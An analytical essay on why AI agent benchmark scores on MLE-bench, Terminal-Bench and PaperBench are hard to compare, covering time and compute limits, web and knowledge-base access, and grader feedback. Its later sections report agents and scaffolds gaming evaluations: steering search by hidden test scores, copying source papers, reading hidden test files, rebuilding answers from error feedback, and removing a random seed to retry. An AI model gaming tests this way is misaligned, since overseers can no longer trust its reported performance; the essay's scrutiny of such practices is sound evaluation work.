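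In extreme cases, rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use an API in a given period, prevent a model from being scored at all. Starace and colleagues wanted to include Claude 3.7 Sonnet in their PaperBench experiments but could not complete the runs because of Anthropic's rate limits. Milder limits are harder to spot. An agent that spends a tenth of a 12-hour run waiting to send requests loses 72 minutes, and readers can't tell this from its score.

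The same delay costs some agents more than others. In OWE-Bench's time sweep, at limits shorter than the full one, the median run of the GPT models spent 93–99% of its time in calls to the model. For the Claude models the range was 32–73%, since they spent more time waiting for programs to finish. If a fraction f of an agent's time goes on model calls and the service becomes k times slower, the agent gets through roughly

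1 / (1 − f + f × k)

of the work it would otherwise have done. With a service 1.5 times slower, an agent with f = 0.95 completes about 68% of its usual work, and one with f = 0.5 completes 80%. (This ignores jobs that run in the background during a model call, which the GPT agents often used.)

These details don't matter if agents rarely reach the limit. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), an evaluation of small coding agents, reports that a session limit stopped 12.6% of a 31-billion-parameter model's runs on one set of tasks, with artificial delays added, but only 0.3% of a smaller model's runs on a workstation. More time doesn't always help, either. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work for set periods on 222 tasks. Asking for a period typically 16 times longer raised the score on only about a quarter of them. In 14 of the 158 GPT-6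 Astra runs they could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then waited by telling the computer to sleep. Many of the *AgentTime* tasks have a definite end, such as answering a question, but agents do tend to gain from extra hours in MLE-bench competitions, which are open-ended.

Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes a leaderboard submission from OpenBlock Labs that seemed to take first place. The company had set a 30-minute limit for every task, when most tasks allowed five minutes. The maintainers replaced the score with a footnote until the company resubmitted with the correct limits. Its agent came first again, which showed that the extra time had not decided the ranking. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) also changes the time limit. It keeps Terminal-Bench 2.1's processor and memory limits but sets a five-hour timeout for each attempt, and it compares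 its results with the official leaderboard as well as with its own baseline.

### Limits on compute, tokens, steps and cost

A benchmark can limit something other than elapsed time, but every choice favours some agents:

| Limit on | What uses it up | Agents it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Everything, including API delays and downloads | Those with fast hardware and a fast model service, or that work in parallel |
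| Compute time, such as GPU-hours | Running programs | Those that think at length and train little |
| Tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) | Model use | Those with concise models, or that leave long training jobs running |
| Steps | Each action or turn | Those that pack a lot into one action |
| Cost | Model fees, and sometimes hardware | Those with cheap models |

Measured compute time depends on whether idle GPU time is included. An agent that alternates ten minutes of thinking with ten minutes of training uses its GPU half the time, so 24 reserved GPU-hours give it 12 hours of training.

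Step limits affect models differently depending on how they divide work into steps, which has little to do with ability. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude and Qwen-Coder models usually write a test script in one step and run it in the next, while GPT and Gemini models do both in a single command. A step limit would count this work as two steps for the first group and one for the second.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* argues that token counts aren't comparable across models or providers, and recommends reporting cost in dollars together with the price list. Token counts and dollar costs can rank models in opposite orders. On OWE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra used 89 million tokens per attempt and cost $235, while Claude Fable 5.2 used 211 million and cost $105.

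The best model depends on the kind of limit. Fable led at the full time limit, but Astra scored highest at equal token use, at every level its runs reached. At equal cost, another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, led from about $0.33 to about $50 per attempt. Cole and colleagues limited only time and calculated token use and cost from the finished runs, so agents told of a token or cost limit might have behaved differently.

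A benchmark can also exclude queueing from the time it counts. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which studies teams of agents, replaces elapsed time with a figure calculated from the measured running time of each tool and the number of tokens the model handles. When several agents work at once, the figure covers only the longest chain of steps in which each had to wait for the one before. A busy API therefore does not affect the result, though slow hardware still does.

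### How far Anthropic's advice carries

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks publish both the floor and the ceiling for every task, and set them close enough that scores at the two differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the specification met this criterion. Other benchmarks will need other multiples, so maintainers should report the one they use. Anthropic also suggests running evaluations at several times of day and on several days to average out delays.

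Anthropic advises readers to distrust leads of under 3 points until the teams have documented and matched their configurations. I think that threshold is too low for Terminal-Bench, where a 3-point lead can be chance even when the configurations match. Anthropic puts ordinary sampling error at 1–2 points, but five passes through 89 tasks make only 445 runs. At a success rate of 70%, the 95% interval is about 4 points either way, which Gupta and colleagues also report. Narrowing that to 2 points either way would take about 2,000 runs.

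The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since adopted the method. For version 4.0, the tasks were first run with ample resources, and limits on time, processor cores and memory were then set at levels that did not affect the results. Every task now allows eight hours, which leading models rarely use up. Snorkel AI, a company that helped with the benchmark, says that some tasks in version 3.0 had failed because their limits were too low for the work required. The adoption suggests that the method is practical, but it doesn't independently confirm the findings of Anthropic's study, because Gian Segato, who wrote the study, also ran the calibration for version 4.0.

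The original experiment covered coding and command-line tasks on one company's cluster. Other Anthropic models showed the same trend, though its size varied, and Anthropic did not rigorously test other companies' models. Gupta and colleagues' results make it unlikely that the effect is limited to Claude or to Anthropic's machines.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on GPU-heavy machine learning tasks, so the size of the effect on MLE-bench or PaperBench is unknown. It could be larger than on Terminal-Bench, because agents that load big datasets are more likely to hit a memory limit, and a crash late in a 24-hour run loses more work. GPU memory may cause less trouble, because exceeding it usually produces an error message that the agent can read and respond to by training a smaller model.

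The calibration method may also fit these benchmarks poorly, because it relies on finding a level beyond which extra resources stop changing the score. AIRA2's medal rate on a single GPU was still rising between 24 and 72 hours, so no such level appeared within the range tested. The maintainers of a benchmark like MLE-bench could calibrate the memory ceiling this way, but they would have to pick a time limit and a GPU and require everyone to use them.

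## What "internet access" and "external knowledge" cover

Time and memory limits have units, but teams usually report internet access as a yes or a no, if they report it at all. They do the same for external knowledge, which is task-relevant material that the agent finds online or that its developers supply beforehand. Each label covers several permissions, some much more valuable to the agent than others. For example, "internet access" can mean permission to install a Python package or to read the competition's winning solution.

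| Permission | How it can raise a score | Needs a connection during the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Installing packages | The agent can use a specialised library instead of writing its own version | Yes, unless the packages are already installed |
| Downloading pretrained weights (the stored parameters of a model that someone else has trained) | The agent can adapt a model that already handles images or text well | Yes, unless the weights are already on disk |
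| Calling other language models | A stronger model can help write code or label data | Usually |
| Searching the web | The agent can find out which methods work on similar problems | Yes |
| Reading past solutions | The agent learns what won on this very task | Yes, unless the solutions are in its prompt |
| Using a prepared knowledge base | The agent starts with advice its developers have collected | No |

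An agent can therefore be offline and still have a great deal of outside help. A setup can also use the internet without giving the agent outside help. If the agent's language model runs on a company's servers, the scaffold needs a connection to reach it, even when the agent's own code has none.

Pretrained weights probably matter most in competitions with few training examples. One MLE-bench competition provides 3,662 labelled photographs of retinas, and the benchmark sets some aside for the test. A model already trained on millions of ordinary photographs can do well with the rest, while one trained from scratch will probably struggle. Pretrained weights usually help much less when the data is a table of numbers.

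On MLE-bench, downloaded models can also leak the answers. Most of its test sets come from Kaggle's public training data, so any published model trained on the full original data was also trained on those test answers. In at least four competitions, including two on toxic comments, the original test labels are public, and the benchmark grades against them. An agent could unknowingly download a contaminated model and get an inflated score without looking at a solution. How often this happens is unknown.

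### What the benchmarks forbid, and how they check

Chan and colleagues supply two tools for catching agents that break MLE-bench's rules, including the ban on looking up other people's solutions. One uses GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to check the agent's logs and code for predictions written by hand, calls to an outside language model, and attempts to get data or code by unauthorised means. In their tests, it flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning submissions for handwritten predictions, but human reviewers cleared all of them.

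The other tool, Dolos, compares the agent's code with the top 50 public notebooks for the competition. It ignores the names of variables and functions, so renaming them doesn't hide copying. A similarity above 60% leads to disqualification and a review. None of the medal-winning submissions that Chan and colleagues checked exceeded this threshold.

Dolos can detect copied code but not copied ideas. Suppose an agent reads that the winner averaged five large image models trained at high resolution, and writes its own program to do the same. The similarity score could be low even though the agent took the most valuable part of the solution. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that reused high-level strategies are hard to detect.

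Log inspection can also miss solutions in a prepared knowledge base, because any reading of them happened before the run. The rules seem more lenient here. An agent may not look up a solution, but Chan and colleagues only ask developers to report any partial or complete Kaggle solutions that its prompts contain.

Chen and colleagues ran both tools on their agent MARS. The log inspection found no violations, no submission exceeded 60% similarity, and the similarity scores were distributed much like those of AIRA-dojo. This is good evidence that MARS did not copy public notebooks. But MARS searches the web for models and AIRA-dojo apparently does not, so passing these checks doesn't show whether an agent used the web.

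PaperBench lets agents browse the web, but each paper has a blacklist that covers its original code and other online replications. Under its rules, developers should also give the agent access keys for the online services it needs, such as Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. After the runs, Starace and colleagues searched the logs for blacklisted addresses and reviewed the matches by hand. They found 10 violations in 646 runs, or about 1.5%, and set those runs' scores to zero.

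A search for blacklisted addresses will miss the same code hosted elsewhere. People may also publish new replications of the 20 papers, and someone has to add each one to the blacklist.

The blacklist also leaves out a lot of useful code. Papers usually compare a new method with older ones, and the original code for an older method is often neither the authors' own nor a replication of their paper. In the invented rubric from the first section, the agent failed the requirement to write the comparison method. If it could meet that requirement by adapting published code, its score would rise from 50% to 67%. An agent that can browse may therefore have less work to do than one that works offline, even if both follow PaperBench's rules.

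Some web access could also be justified on MLE-bench, because Kaggle's human competitors could read the discussions and code that others shared before the deadline. An agent with no access has less help than they did. But winners typically explained their approaches after the competition ended, so an agent with open access can read explanations that the competitors didn't have.

Evaluators can restrict network access in advance instead of checking logs afterwards. For closed test environments, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends blocking outside retrieval and allowing connections only to approved addresses. For MLE-bench, these might be a package index and a site for pretrained models. Such a list would keep agents away from Kaggle's discussion pages, but they could still download weights trained on the competition's data.

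### What the leaderboard entries used

The MLE-bench leaderboard has no column for external knowledge. During the 2026 dispute over the leaderboard, one participant compiled one from the teams' papers and code. Of the 24 entries from outside OpenAI, the participant judged that 15 used external knowledge and five did not. The teams behind the other four had published too little to tell.

The participant also separated agents that search the web during the run (MLE-STAR, KAPSO and MARS+) from agents that come with a prepared knowledge base (MLEvolve and ML-Master 2.0). The developers' descriptions support most but not all of this grouping.

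*MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that uses a search engine to find effective models on the web, builds a first solution from them and then refines it part by part. The agent won medals in 64% of the Lite competitions.

Similarly, MARS and MARS+ have a Search Agent that uses web search tools to collect candidate models from several families before the main search for solutions begins. MARS bases its first solution on the most lightweight of these models, according to Chen and colleagues.

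KAPSO, which appears on the leaderboard as Leeroo, is a less clear case, because its paper supports "prepared knowledge base" but leaves "web search during the run" open. *KAPSO* (Nadafian, Mohammadshahi and Yazdani, 2026) describes a knowledge base drawn from more than 2,000 data and machine learning repositories. The system can also start from an existing repository when it finds a close enough match, which could save much more work than a list of recommended models. Web search results can feed the knowledge base, and a separate, optional operation looks for new material online. The description of the MLE-bench runs covers the order of steps, the 24-hour limit and a $200 budget, but not whether that operation was switched on. Nadafian and colleagues also released a list of the repositories, so outsiders could check whether any contain solutions to the benchmark's competitions.

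Chen and colleagues report that ML-Master 2.0's developers used 407 Kaggle competitions as a warm-up to build knowledge before the test. How much this helps depends on how closely those competitions resemble the 75 in the benchmark. An approach that works well in one image competition often works in another, so the benefit could be large even if no competition is in both sets. MLEvolve's store of advice on which models to try seems much narrower, but both agents get the same "yes" in a yes-or-no column.

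### When the labels disagree

Chen and colleagues included a column headed "Knowledge Base" in their own comparison of agents. It conflicts with the participant's column for four of the ten agents that both cover:

| Agent | Knowledge base, according to Chen and colleagues | External knowledge, according to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE, AIRA-dojo | None | No |
| Famou-Agent | An expert knowledge base | Yes |
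| Leeroo (KAPSO) | Material from varied sources | Yes |
| ML-Master 2.0 | 407 Kaggle competitions | Yes |
| InternAgent | Unknown | Yes |
| ML-Master, R&D-Agent | None | Yes |
| MARS, MARS+ | None | Yes |

For MARS and MARS+, both columns can be right, because neither agent has a stored knowledge base but both search the web for models. The same difference in definitions may explain the conflict over ML-Master and R&D-Agent, or one of the two columns may be wrong.

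The definition affects how to read the main experiment in the MARS paper. Chen and colleagues ran three agents with Gemini 3 Pro on the same hardware for 24 hours. MARS won medals in 56.0% of competitions, AIRA-dojo in 37.8% and AIDE in 32.4%. The paper accurately describes the environment as having no external knowledge bases, but MARS also got a list of candidate models from the web. Some of its 18-point lead over AIRA-dojo could come from that list. The paper's ablations (tests that remove or change one component at a time) cover the modular code, the memory and the search procedure, but not the web search.

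This is a fair comparison of three scaffolds if web search is part of the MARS scaffold, but if web search is an environment setting, the scaffolds were not compared under matched settings. Both views are defensible. Either way, the lead doesn't show how much MARS gains from the components its developers emphasise.

The word "network" can also be unclear. *Cobra Agent*, a web page from Dalpha, a startup that makes AI software for commerce brands, reports a medal rate of 79.1% for the company's agent on all 75 competitions. The agent runs its code in a sandbox (an environment isolated from other systems) and does no web search during the run, but it may download pretrained weights. Dalpha names the two permissions separately. Calling this setup "no network access" would be wrong, and calling it "internet access" would suggest that the agent could search for solutions.

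A precise description can still be wrong, because evaluators can misunderstand their own sandbox. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that a misconfiguration had connected supposedly simulated tests to the real internet.

### How much access is worth

Direct evidence on this is scarce. Chen and colleagues report no run of MARS without web search, and Nadafian and colleagues report no run of KAPSO without its knowledge base. There also seems to be no published PaperBench experiment that compares results with and without web access.

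Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) ran the closest test on MLE-bench in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. They built a simple coding agent, Malena, and tried various additions to it while keeping the model, hardware and time limit fixed. The additions included a tool for searching Hugging Face for models and a set of eight short guides to general practice, such as how to get a strong first result from pretrained models. Overall, they concluded that none of the standard components they added improved on the plain agent.

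Even so, a tool for finding models is different from permission to download them. A strong language model can probably name a suitable image model without searching, but that knowledge is of little use without the weights. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well Malena would perform without an internet connection or weights on disk.

Brilliantov and colleagues also ran four published agents, including MLEvolve, on 30 of the competitions under the same conditions as Malena. With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of competitions, and the best of the four won them in 47.1%. With a much smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, MLEvolve had a higher average than Malena, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. This fits the idea that prepared advice helps weaker models more because stronger ones already know most of it. But MLEvolve and Malena differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't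 isolate the effect of the advice.

Language models are themselves a source of outside knowledge. Brilliantov and colleagues found that Malena arrived at pseudo-labelling when run with each of two language models, although it had no prepared knowledge base to suggest the technique. Pseudo-labelling, which is popular on Kaggle, uses a model's own predictions on unlabelled data as extra training data.

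Chan and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o was remembering solutions to particular competitions, rather than applying general techniques, by rewriting all 75 competition descriptions to hide where they came from. GPT-4o with AIDE won medals in 8.4% of the disguised competitions and 8.5% of the originals. The researchers also found no link between GPT-4o's performance on a competition and its base model's familiarity with the competition's page and most popular discussion posts. These results suggest that memorised solutions did not inflate GPT-4o's score, but they are weak evidence about current models, which may remember more and make better use of what they remember.

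Web search should help most when the best available method is newer than the language model's training data. If so, the benefit of search will vary by model and by competition, and no single score correction will make an agent with search comparable to one without it.

Measuring the effect properly would take a lot of compute. A team could run one agent under four conditions: offline with common weights on disk, with access to a model-hosting site, with web search but no access to past solutions, and with a prepared knowledge base. Running three seeds per condition on all 75 competitions would take 4 × 3 × 1,800 = 21,600 GPU-hours at the recommended setup. The 22 Lite competitions would take 6,336 GPU-hours, but they include few of the harder problems on which outside knowledge might matter most.

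## What the agent learns from the grader

Web search and prepared advice help an agent write better solutions. Information from the grader shows which of the agent's solutions would win a medal, so the medal rate can rise even if the solutions stay the same.

Teams run MLE-bench on their own machines, which hold both the grader and the test answers. Chan and colleagues supply a command, `mlebench grade-sample`, that scores a single file, and a team can call it at any point in a run. How much of the result reaches the agent depends on the scaffold. The table lists the possibilities, from least information to most:

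| What reaches the agent or its scaffold | What the medal rate measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Whether the one file the agent hands in is valid and good enough for a medal |
| Whether a file has the right format | The same, with fewer runs lost to formatting errors |
| A signal to stop once a candidate earns a medal | Whether any candidate the agent tried would earn a medal |
| The test score of each finished candidate, for choosing the final submission | Whether any candidate the agent tried would earn a medal |
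| The test score of each candidate, for guiding the search | How far the search can raise its score on these particular test answers |

### The validation server

In MLE-bench's standard setup, the agent can check its file's format any number of times through a validation server. The server runs the grader on the file but returns only a confirmation or an error message.

A format check can save a good solution from scoring nothing. In Chan and colleagues' tests, o1-preview with AIDE made a submission in 98.4% of attempts, but a valid one in only 82.8%. The agents had access to a server that checked the format, but they didn't always use it, although their prompts encouraged them to.

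Kaggle's human competitors often got more feedback than this. Many competitions allowed up to five submissions a day, each scored on a public leaderboard. But a separate private leaderboard determined the final ranking, and competitors had to choose their submissions without seeing their private scores. Chan and colleagues use the private leaderboard for medals because they found that some Kaggle submissions had overfitted to the public one. Unlike the human competitors, an agent that sees its MLE-bench test score therefore gets feedback from the same data that decides its medal.

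### Stopping, choosing and searching

With a stop signal, the scaffold grades every candidate and ends the run at the first medal. It can do this without passing any grading information to the language model. A scaffold can also let the run continue to the time limit and then submit the candidate with the best test score.

Both methods give the same medal rate for the same set of candidates, because the run earns a medal whenever at least one candidate would. This assumes that the scaffold submits the candidate that triggered the stop. Stopping early uses less compute, but choosing at the end may turn a bronze into a gold, which would not change the medal rate.

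Using the test score to guide the search changes which candidates the agent produces. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes research agents as search policies that move through a space of candidate solutions and modify them step by step. The agent needs a score to decide which candidate to modify next. Normally it uses a validation score, which it computes on training data it has set aside. If it uses the test score instead, it builds later candidates from those that scored well against the test answers.

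### Ten tries at a medal

Suppose an agent produces 10 independent candidates, and each has a 10% chance of a medal. If the agent picks one at random, its medal rate is 10%. If the scaffold stops at the first medal, the run fails only when all 10 candidates fail, so the medal rate is

1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

The candidates are no better, and the run ends after 6.5 of them on average.

Real agents don't pick candidates at random, so 10% is too low a baseline. Suppose an agent uses its own validation scores to choose, and picks a medal-winning candidate 70% of the time when there is one. Its medal rate without test information is then 0.7 × 65% ≈ 46%, so the grader's feedback adds 19 percentage points instead of 55, and it would add less for an agent that judged its own work better.

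The gap also shrinks when candidates succeed or fail together. In each row below, a single candidate still has a 10% chance of a medal on average across the benchmark, but the chance varies more between competitions:

| Chance of a medal for each candidate | One candidate at random | Stop at the first medal in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in every competition | 10% | 65% |
| 20% in half of the competitions, 0% in the rest | 10% | 45% |
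| 50% in a fifth of the competitions, 0% in the rest | 10% | 20% |
| 100% in a tenth of the competitions, 0% in the rest | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, every candidate wins in the easy competitions and none wins in the hard ones, so knowing the test result doesn't help. Candidates within one run are also alike because many are small variations of the same program.

### What eight attempts did for o1-preview

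Chan and colleagues measured how much repeated attempts help with a statistic called pass@k, the share of competitions in which at least one of k attempts earns a medal. They ran the agent n times on each competition, counted the c runs that earned a medal, and calculated

pass@k = average over competitions of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k runs drawn from the n include no medal. For o1-preview with AIDE, n was 16. A competition in which one of the 16 runs earned a medal therefore counts as 50% towards pass@8, because half of all possible sets of eight include that run.

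The agent's success rate rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. If every attempt in every competition had had an independent 16.9% chance of success, eight attempts would have raised the rate to 1 − 0.831^8 = 77%. The actual rise was much smaller because success depended heavily on the competition. o1-preview could succeed in some competitions, but in many others eight attempts were no better than one.

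Even so, a doubling is a large effect. GPT-4o with AIDE reached 17.0% in six attempts, about the same as o1-preview in one. A reader who didn't know the number of attempts would think the two models performed equally well.

Pass@k is a good measure as long as k is reported with the score. A scaffold that stops at the first medal produces a similar score over the candidates within one run, but the leaderboard lists it alongside single attempts, and k is usually unknown. The 34.1% comes from eight separate runs of up to 24 hours each, so it does not estimate what a stop signal would add within a single run, where candidates share one time limit and are probably more alike.

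Choosing by test score also favors lucky classifiers. On a test set of 1,000 images, the measured accuracy of a classifier that is truly 90% accurate has a standard error of about 0.95 points. If their errors were independent, the best of 10 such classifiers would score on average about 1.5 points above its true accuracy, and the best of 100 about 2.4 points above. Real candidates make many of the same errors, so the effect is smaller. It could still matter in the three MLE-bench competitions whose leaderboards the maintainers describe as crowded, where the top score is barely above the median.

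### The disputed entries

In 2026, people on the benchmark's GitHub pages questioned five agents' use of the grader. The maintainers moved two of the agents, LoongFlow and Disarray, to a separate table.

| Agent | Medal rate | Feedback in question | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoongFlow | 62.7% | Test score guides the search | Its published code |
| KAPSO (listed as Leeroo) | 50.7% | Run stops at the first medal | Its published code and paper |
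| Disarray | 77.8% | Unknown in detail | The team's own statement |
| Famou-Agent (three entries) | 43.6%, 59.6%, 64.4% | Test score and medals guide the search | Published code, which conflicts with the team's account of its method |
| Cobra Agent | 79.1% | Agent's tool calls the scoring command | Published part of the tool, which returns only "valid" or "invalid" |

hundredwz (2026), in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, submitted the LoongFlow entry on behalf of its developers. A commenter in the thread, AtrixTang, pointed to lines in the published code that grade each new solution against the test answers. The resulting score serves as the "fitness" that steers an evolutionary search, which repeatedly modifies the more successful solutions. The participant who compiled the external-knowledge column in the previous section also read the code, and found that the score affects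 which solutions the search builds on and when it stops.

AtrixTang argued that a score obtained this way measures how efficiently a search can fit an answer key, not how well its solutions generalise. According to AtrixTang, the developers had acknowledged the practice in an earlier GitHub discussion. The developers did not answer the objection in the submission thread.

LoongFlow scored 1.3 points higher than MLEvolve, even though it used Gemini 3 Flash, a lighter model than MLEvolve's Gemini 3 Pro. LoongFlow's scaffold may be better, but feedback from the grader could also explain the whole lead.

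Nadafian and colleagues disclose in their paper that a KAPSO run stops early if it achieves any medal. The published code grades every valid submission and ends the run when one earns a medal. KAPSO's score therefore measures whether it found a medal-winning solution within its limits, not whether it could have recognised one. Stopping early also prevents KAPSO from losing a medal through later mistakes, such as replacing a good solution with one that only looks better, as AIDE tended to do. How much KAPSO gained is unknown, because that depends on how many candidates it tried and how well it would have chosen among them.

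A narrowly worded disclosure may not cover this kind of feedback. In *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, warlockee (2026) submitted another agent and stated that its scaffold exposes no test-set signals to the agent during a run. The same statement could arguably be true of a scaffold that stops at the first medal, because it can end the run without telling the agent anything. Orze's submission avoids this ambiguity by adding that the final files were chosen using internal validation scores alone.

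When they submitted, Disarray's developers reported that they had used test-set feedback. As of March 2026 they had published neither code nor a paper, so outsiders could not check what form the feedback took. The most specific account is Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Team Reclaimed the Top Spot*, an article favourable to Baidu, which developed the rival Famou-Agent. It reports that Disarray used yes-or-no feedback from the private test set along with outside data, and cites an error of 0.0 on GPS tasks.

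That perfect result may have a different cause. Chan and colleagues list smartphone-decimeter-2022, a competition about locating phones by satellite, as a task with known faults, because files supplied with the test data make a perfect score trivial. An agent could get zero error there without learning anything from the grader.

Disarray's lead was largest on the hardest competitions. It won medals in 71.1% of the High-complexity competitions, against 46.7% for the next-best entry in March 2026, while its lead on the Low-complexity ones was about 11 points. Feedback from the grader could explain this pattern, because it should help most where a single candidate rarely wins. But Disarray also combined four leading language models, which could explain it too.

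### Famou-Agent and Cobra Agent

The published code for Famou-Agent conflicts with the developers' account. *The FM Agent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version as an evolutionary search that keeps several populations of solutions, ranks them by a fitness score, and mutates and combines them. It is unclear which data that fitness score came from.

All three leaderboard entries linked to the same public repository. The participant who examined the LoongFlow code found only one program there for evaluating MLE-bench solutions. It graded each candidate on the test set and calculated

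fitness = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) + medal bonus

with a bonus of 1 for bronze, 2 for silver and 3 for gold. (The program reversed the sign of the score in competitions where lower is better.) The first term is always between 0 and 1, so any candidate with a bronze ranks above every candidate without a medal. Raising a classifier's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.91 adds 0.002 to its fitness, while crossing the bronze threshold adds 1. A search that maximises this number is aiming almost directly at the medal rate.

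The disputed program returns its result as `combined_score`, the same name that Baidu's manual uses for the number that Famou rewrites code to increase. The program therefore fits the product's normal design. But according to the manual, users choose how to calculate the score, and they could just as easily base it on validation data.

The developers said in one submission that their agent got feedback only from a separate validation set. Machine Heart likewise reports that the 64.4% entry used no private feedback. In February 2026, people raised concerns about test-set feedback on the leaderboard. The repository's contents disappeared on 15 March, although earlier copies remained available. According to the same participant, the developers had published no code to support their account.

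The surviving code shows that the project included a program that optimised for test scores, but not that the leaderboard runs used it. The evidence is weaker for the two later entries, because version 2 of the agent produced them and the repository holds only version 1, as BenMyoung noted in *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results* when submitting a competing agent.

That competitor was Dalpha's Cobra Agent, which Dalpha says selects its submissions by internal validation, without hidden test-set feedback. After commenters asked for more evidence, the company published some code the agent had written and part of a tool called `validate_submission`. One commenter noticed that the tool could have used the official validation server but instead runs `mlebench grade-sample`, which outputs the score, the medal thresholds and any medal earned.

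The published part of the tool discards this output and shows the agent only whether the file is valid. BenMyoung replied that the developers started with the scoring command because it was readily available, found its logged output useful for early debugging, and never switched. The agent called the tool 20 times or more in some runs and five times or fewer in others.

Calls to the grader are little evidence that the agent saw its score, since the official server also runs the grader without showing the agent the score. The visible code supports Dalpha's account, but the function that runs the command and the logs of what the agent saw are not public. Outsiders can't rule out that the score reached the agent some other way, though nobody has shown that it did.

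Commenters also asked about AI4Code, a competition to correctly order the cells of a programming notebook. Cobra Agent scored between 0.855 and 0.861, just above the bronze threshold of 0.853, while no other agent had exceeded 0.836. One commenter found six features of the winning Kaggle solution in Cobra's code, but added that a language model could have learned them from public material in its training data. An unusually high score is weak evidence of test-set feedback, because a better search or a remembered solution could also produce it.

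### When access makes a score misleading

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide a standard for judging these cases in a broader audit, *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* They examined 2,385 records of agent runs and asked whether the benchmark exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the shortcut earned credit meant for the intended ability. Where they could, they also measured the inflation as the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it.

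They sorted the shortcuts by where they enter the evaluation. The last column covers 352 runs with misleading scores, from the audits that had complete records:

| Source of the shortcut | Meaning | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer source | Public material gives away the answer | 303 |
| Hidden state | The agent can read test files or settings meant to stay hidden | 36 |
| Generation mechanism | A pattern in how the benchmark creates its tasks reveals the answers | 7 |
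| Evaluation pipeline | A flaw in the grading gives credit for a trick or an invalid result | 6 |
| Interaction feedback | Repeated responses from the evaluator reveal hidden information | 0 |

Test scores that reach an agent during a run count as interaction feedback. The zero in that category is not much reassurance for MLE-bench, which Shao and colleagues did not audit. Leaks through feedback can also inflate scores a lot. The team behind another benchmark, EdgeBench, reported that an agent reconstructed the hidden answers from detailed error feedback on more than 400 submissions, which raised its score by 0.835.

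Chan and colleagues list four MLE-bench competitions in which the supplied data leaks test information, including one about pizza requests where a single field reveals the outcome. Four medals are worth 5.3 percentage points, so an agent that exploits these leaks can gain several points without contacting the grader.

Shao and colleagues found that the share of passing runs with misleading scores varied widely between benchmarks. On Frontier Science, a set of scientific research tasks, it was 67.0%, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied from it. Runs that closely matched the source averaged 0.850, against 0.403 for the others. On AutoLab, which sets research and engineering tasks, the rate was 66.7%. It was 21.7% or lower on every other benchmark, and zero on five of them. Several of these rates come from runs that the researchers picked because they looked suspicious,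 so those rates don't estimate how common the problem is.

The AutoLab figure of 24 out of 36 counts tasks in which a shortcut existed, including some where the agent ignored it and solved the problem properly. In one task, the agent could have read the stored expected results and returned them, but it wrote a working program instead.

A language model made the initial judgements. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had also labelled, it flagged 31 as copied, 29 of them correctly. It missed nine other copied runs, so the Frontier Science rate may be too low.

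By these standards, the published code shows that test information was available to LoongFlow and KAPSO and that their scaffolds used it. The size of the effect is unknown because there seems to be no published rerun of either agent with the feedback switched off. It is still unclear whether the scaffolds of Famou-Agent and Cobra Agent used test information.

### Benchmarks that return a score by design

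Whether test feedback is a breach depends on the task. Li and colleagues also used FM Agent to pack 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. It reached 2.63597, slightly better than the 2.63586 of AlphaEvolve, an earlier system from Google. The agent can measure the sum exactly at every step, and how it found a packing doesn't affect the packing's quality. In a prediction contest, however, the test answers stand in for future data, so once a search has used them, the test score no longer shows how the model would do on new cases.

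Several benchmarks let agents submit repeatedly and get a score each time. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 problems from four of these benchmarks, which cover algorithm design, programming contests, machine learning research and GPU code. It recorded the best score each agent had reached as the agent used more tokens. On MLE-bench, reporting the best test score so far would amount to choosing the submission by test score, but here it is the intended measure.

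For comparison, they calculated how much an agent would gain from independent attempts alone. If all attempts come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best overall, so the best of n beats the best of m with probability n / (n + m). The best of 10 therefore beats a single attempt 10 times out of 11, a 400-point lead on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. Each further tenfold increase in attempts adds another 400 points.

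At first, the agents' searches often improved faster than independent attempts would. Their gains then slowed, and by 100 million tokens all four agents were improving more slowly than independent attempts would in the combined results. If MLE-bench agents behave similarly, using the test score to guide a search may add a lot early in a run but less later, compared with picking the best of many fresh attempts. This is only a guess, because the tasks were different.

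When a benchmark gives agents feedback from the grader by design, that feedback is an environment setting, like the time limit. Two scores are comparable only if the agents had similar access to feedback, in both the number of scored submissions and the detail of each response. A single overall score reveals much less than a list of errors for each test case.

Unlimited submissions can undermine even these benchmarks when the outcome is partly random. In another EdgeBench case, involving the computer game NetHack, an agent removed the fixed random seed and made 311 tries, and its score reflected the luckiest results.

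## Why PaperBench scores differ in meaning

PaperBench agents get no feedback from the grader, because they never see the rubric and the judge starts only after they finish. Scores can still mean very different things, because teams vary the scaffold, the time limit, the papers, the judge and even the kinds of requirement they grade.

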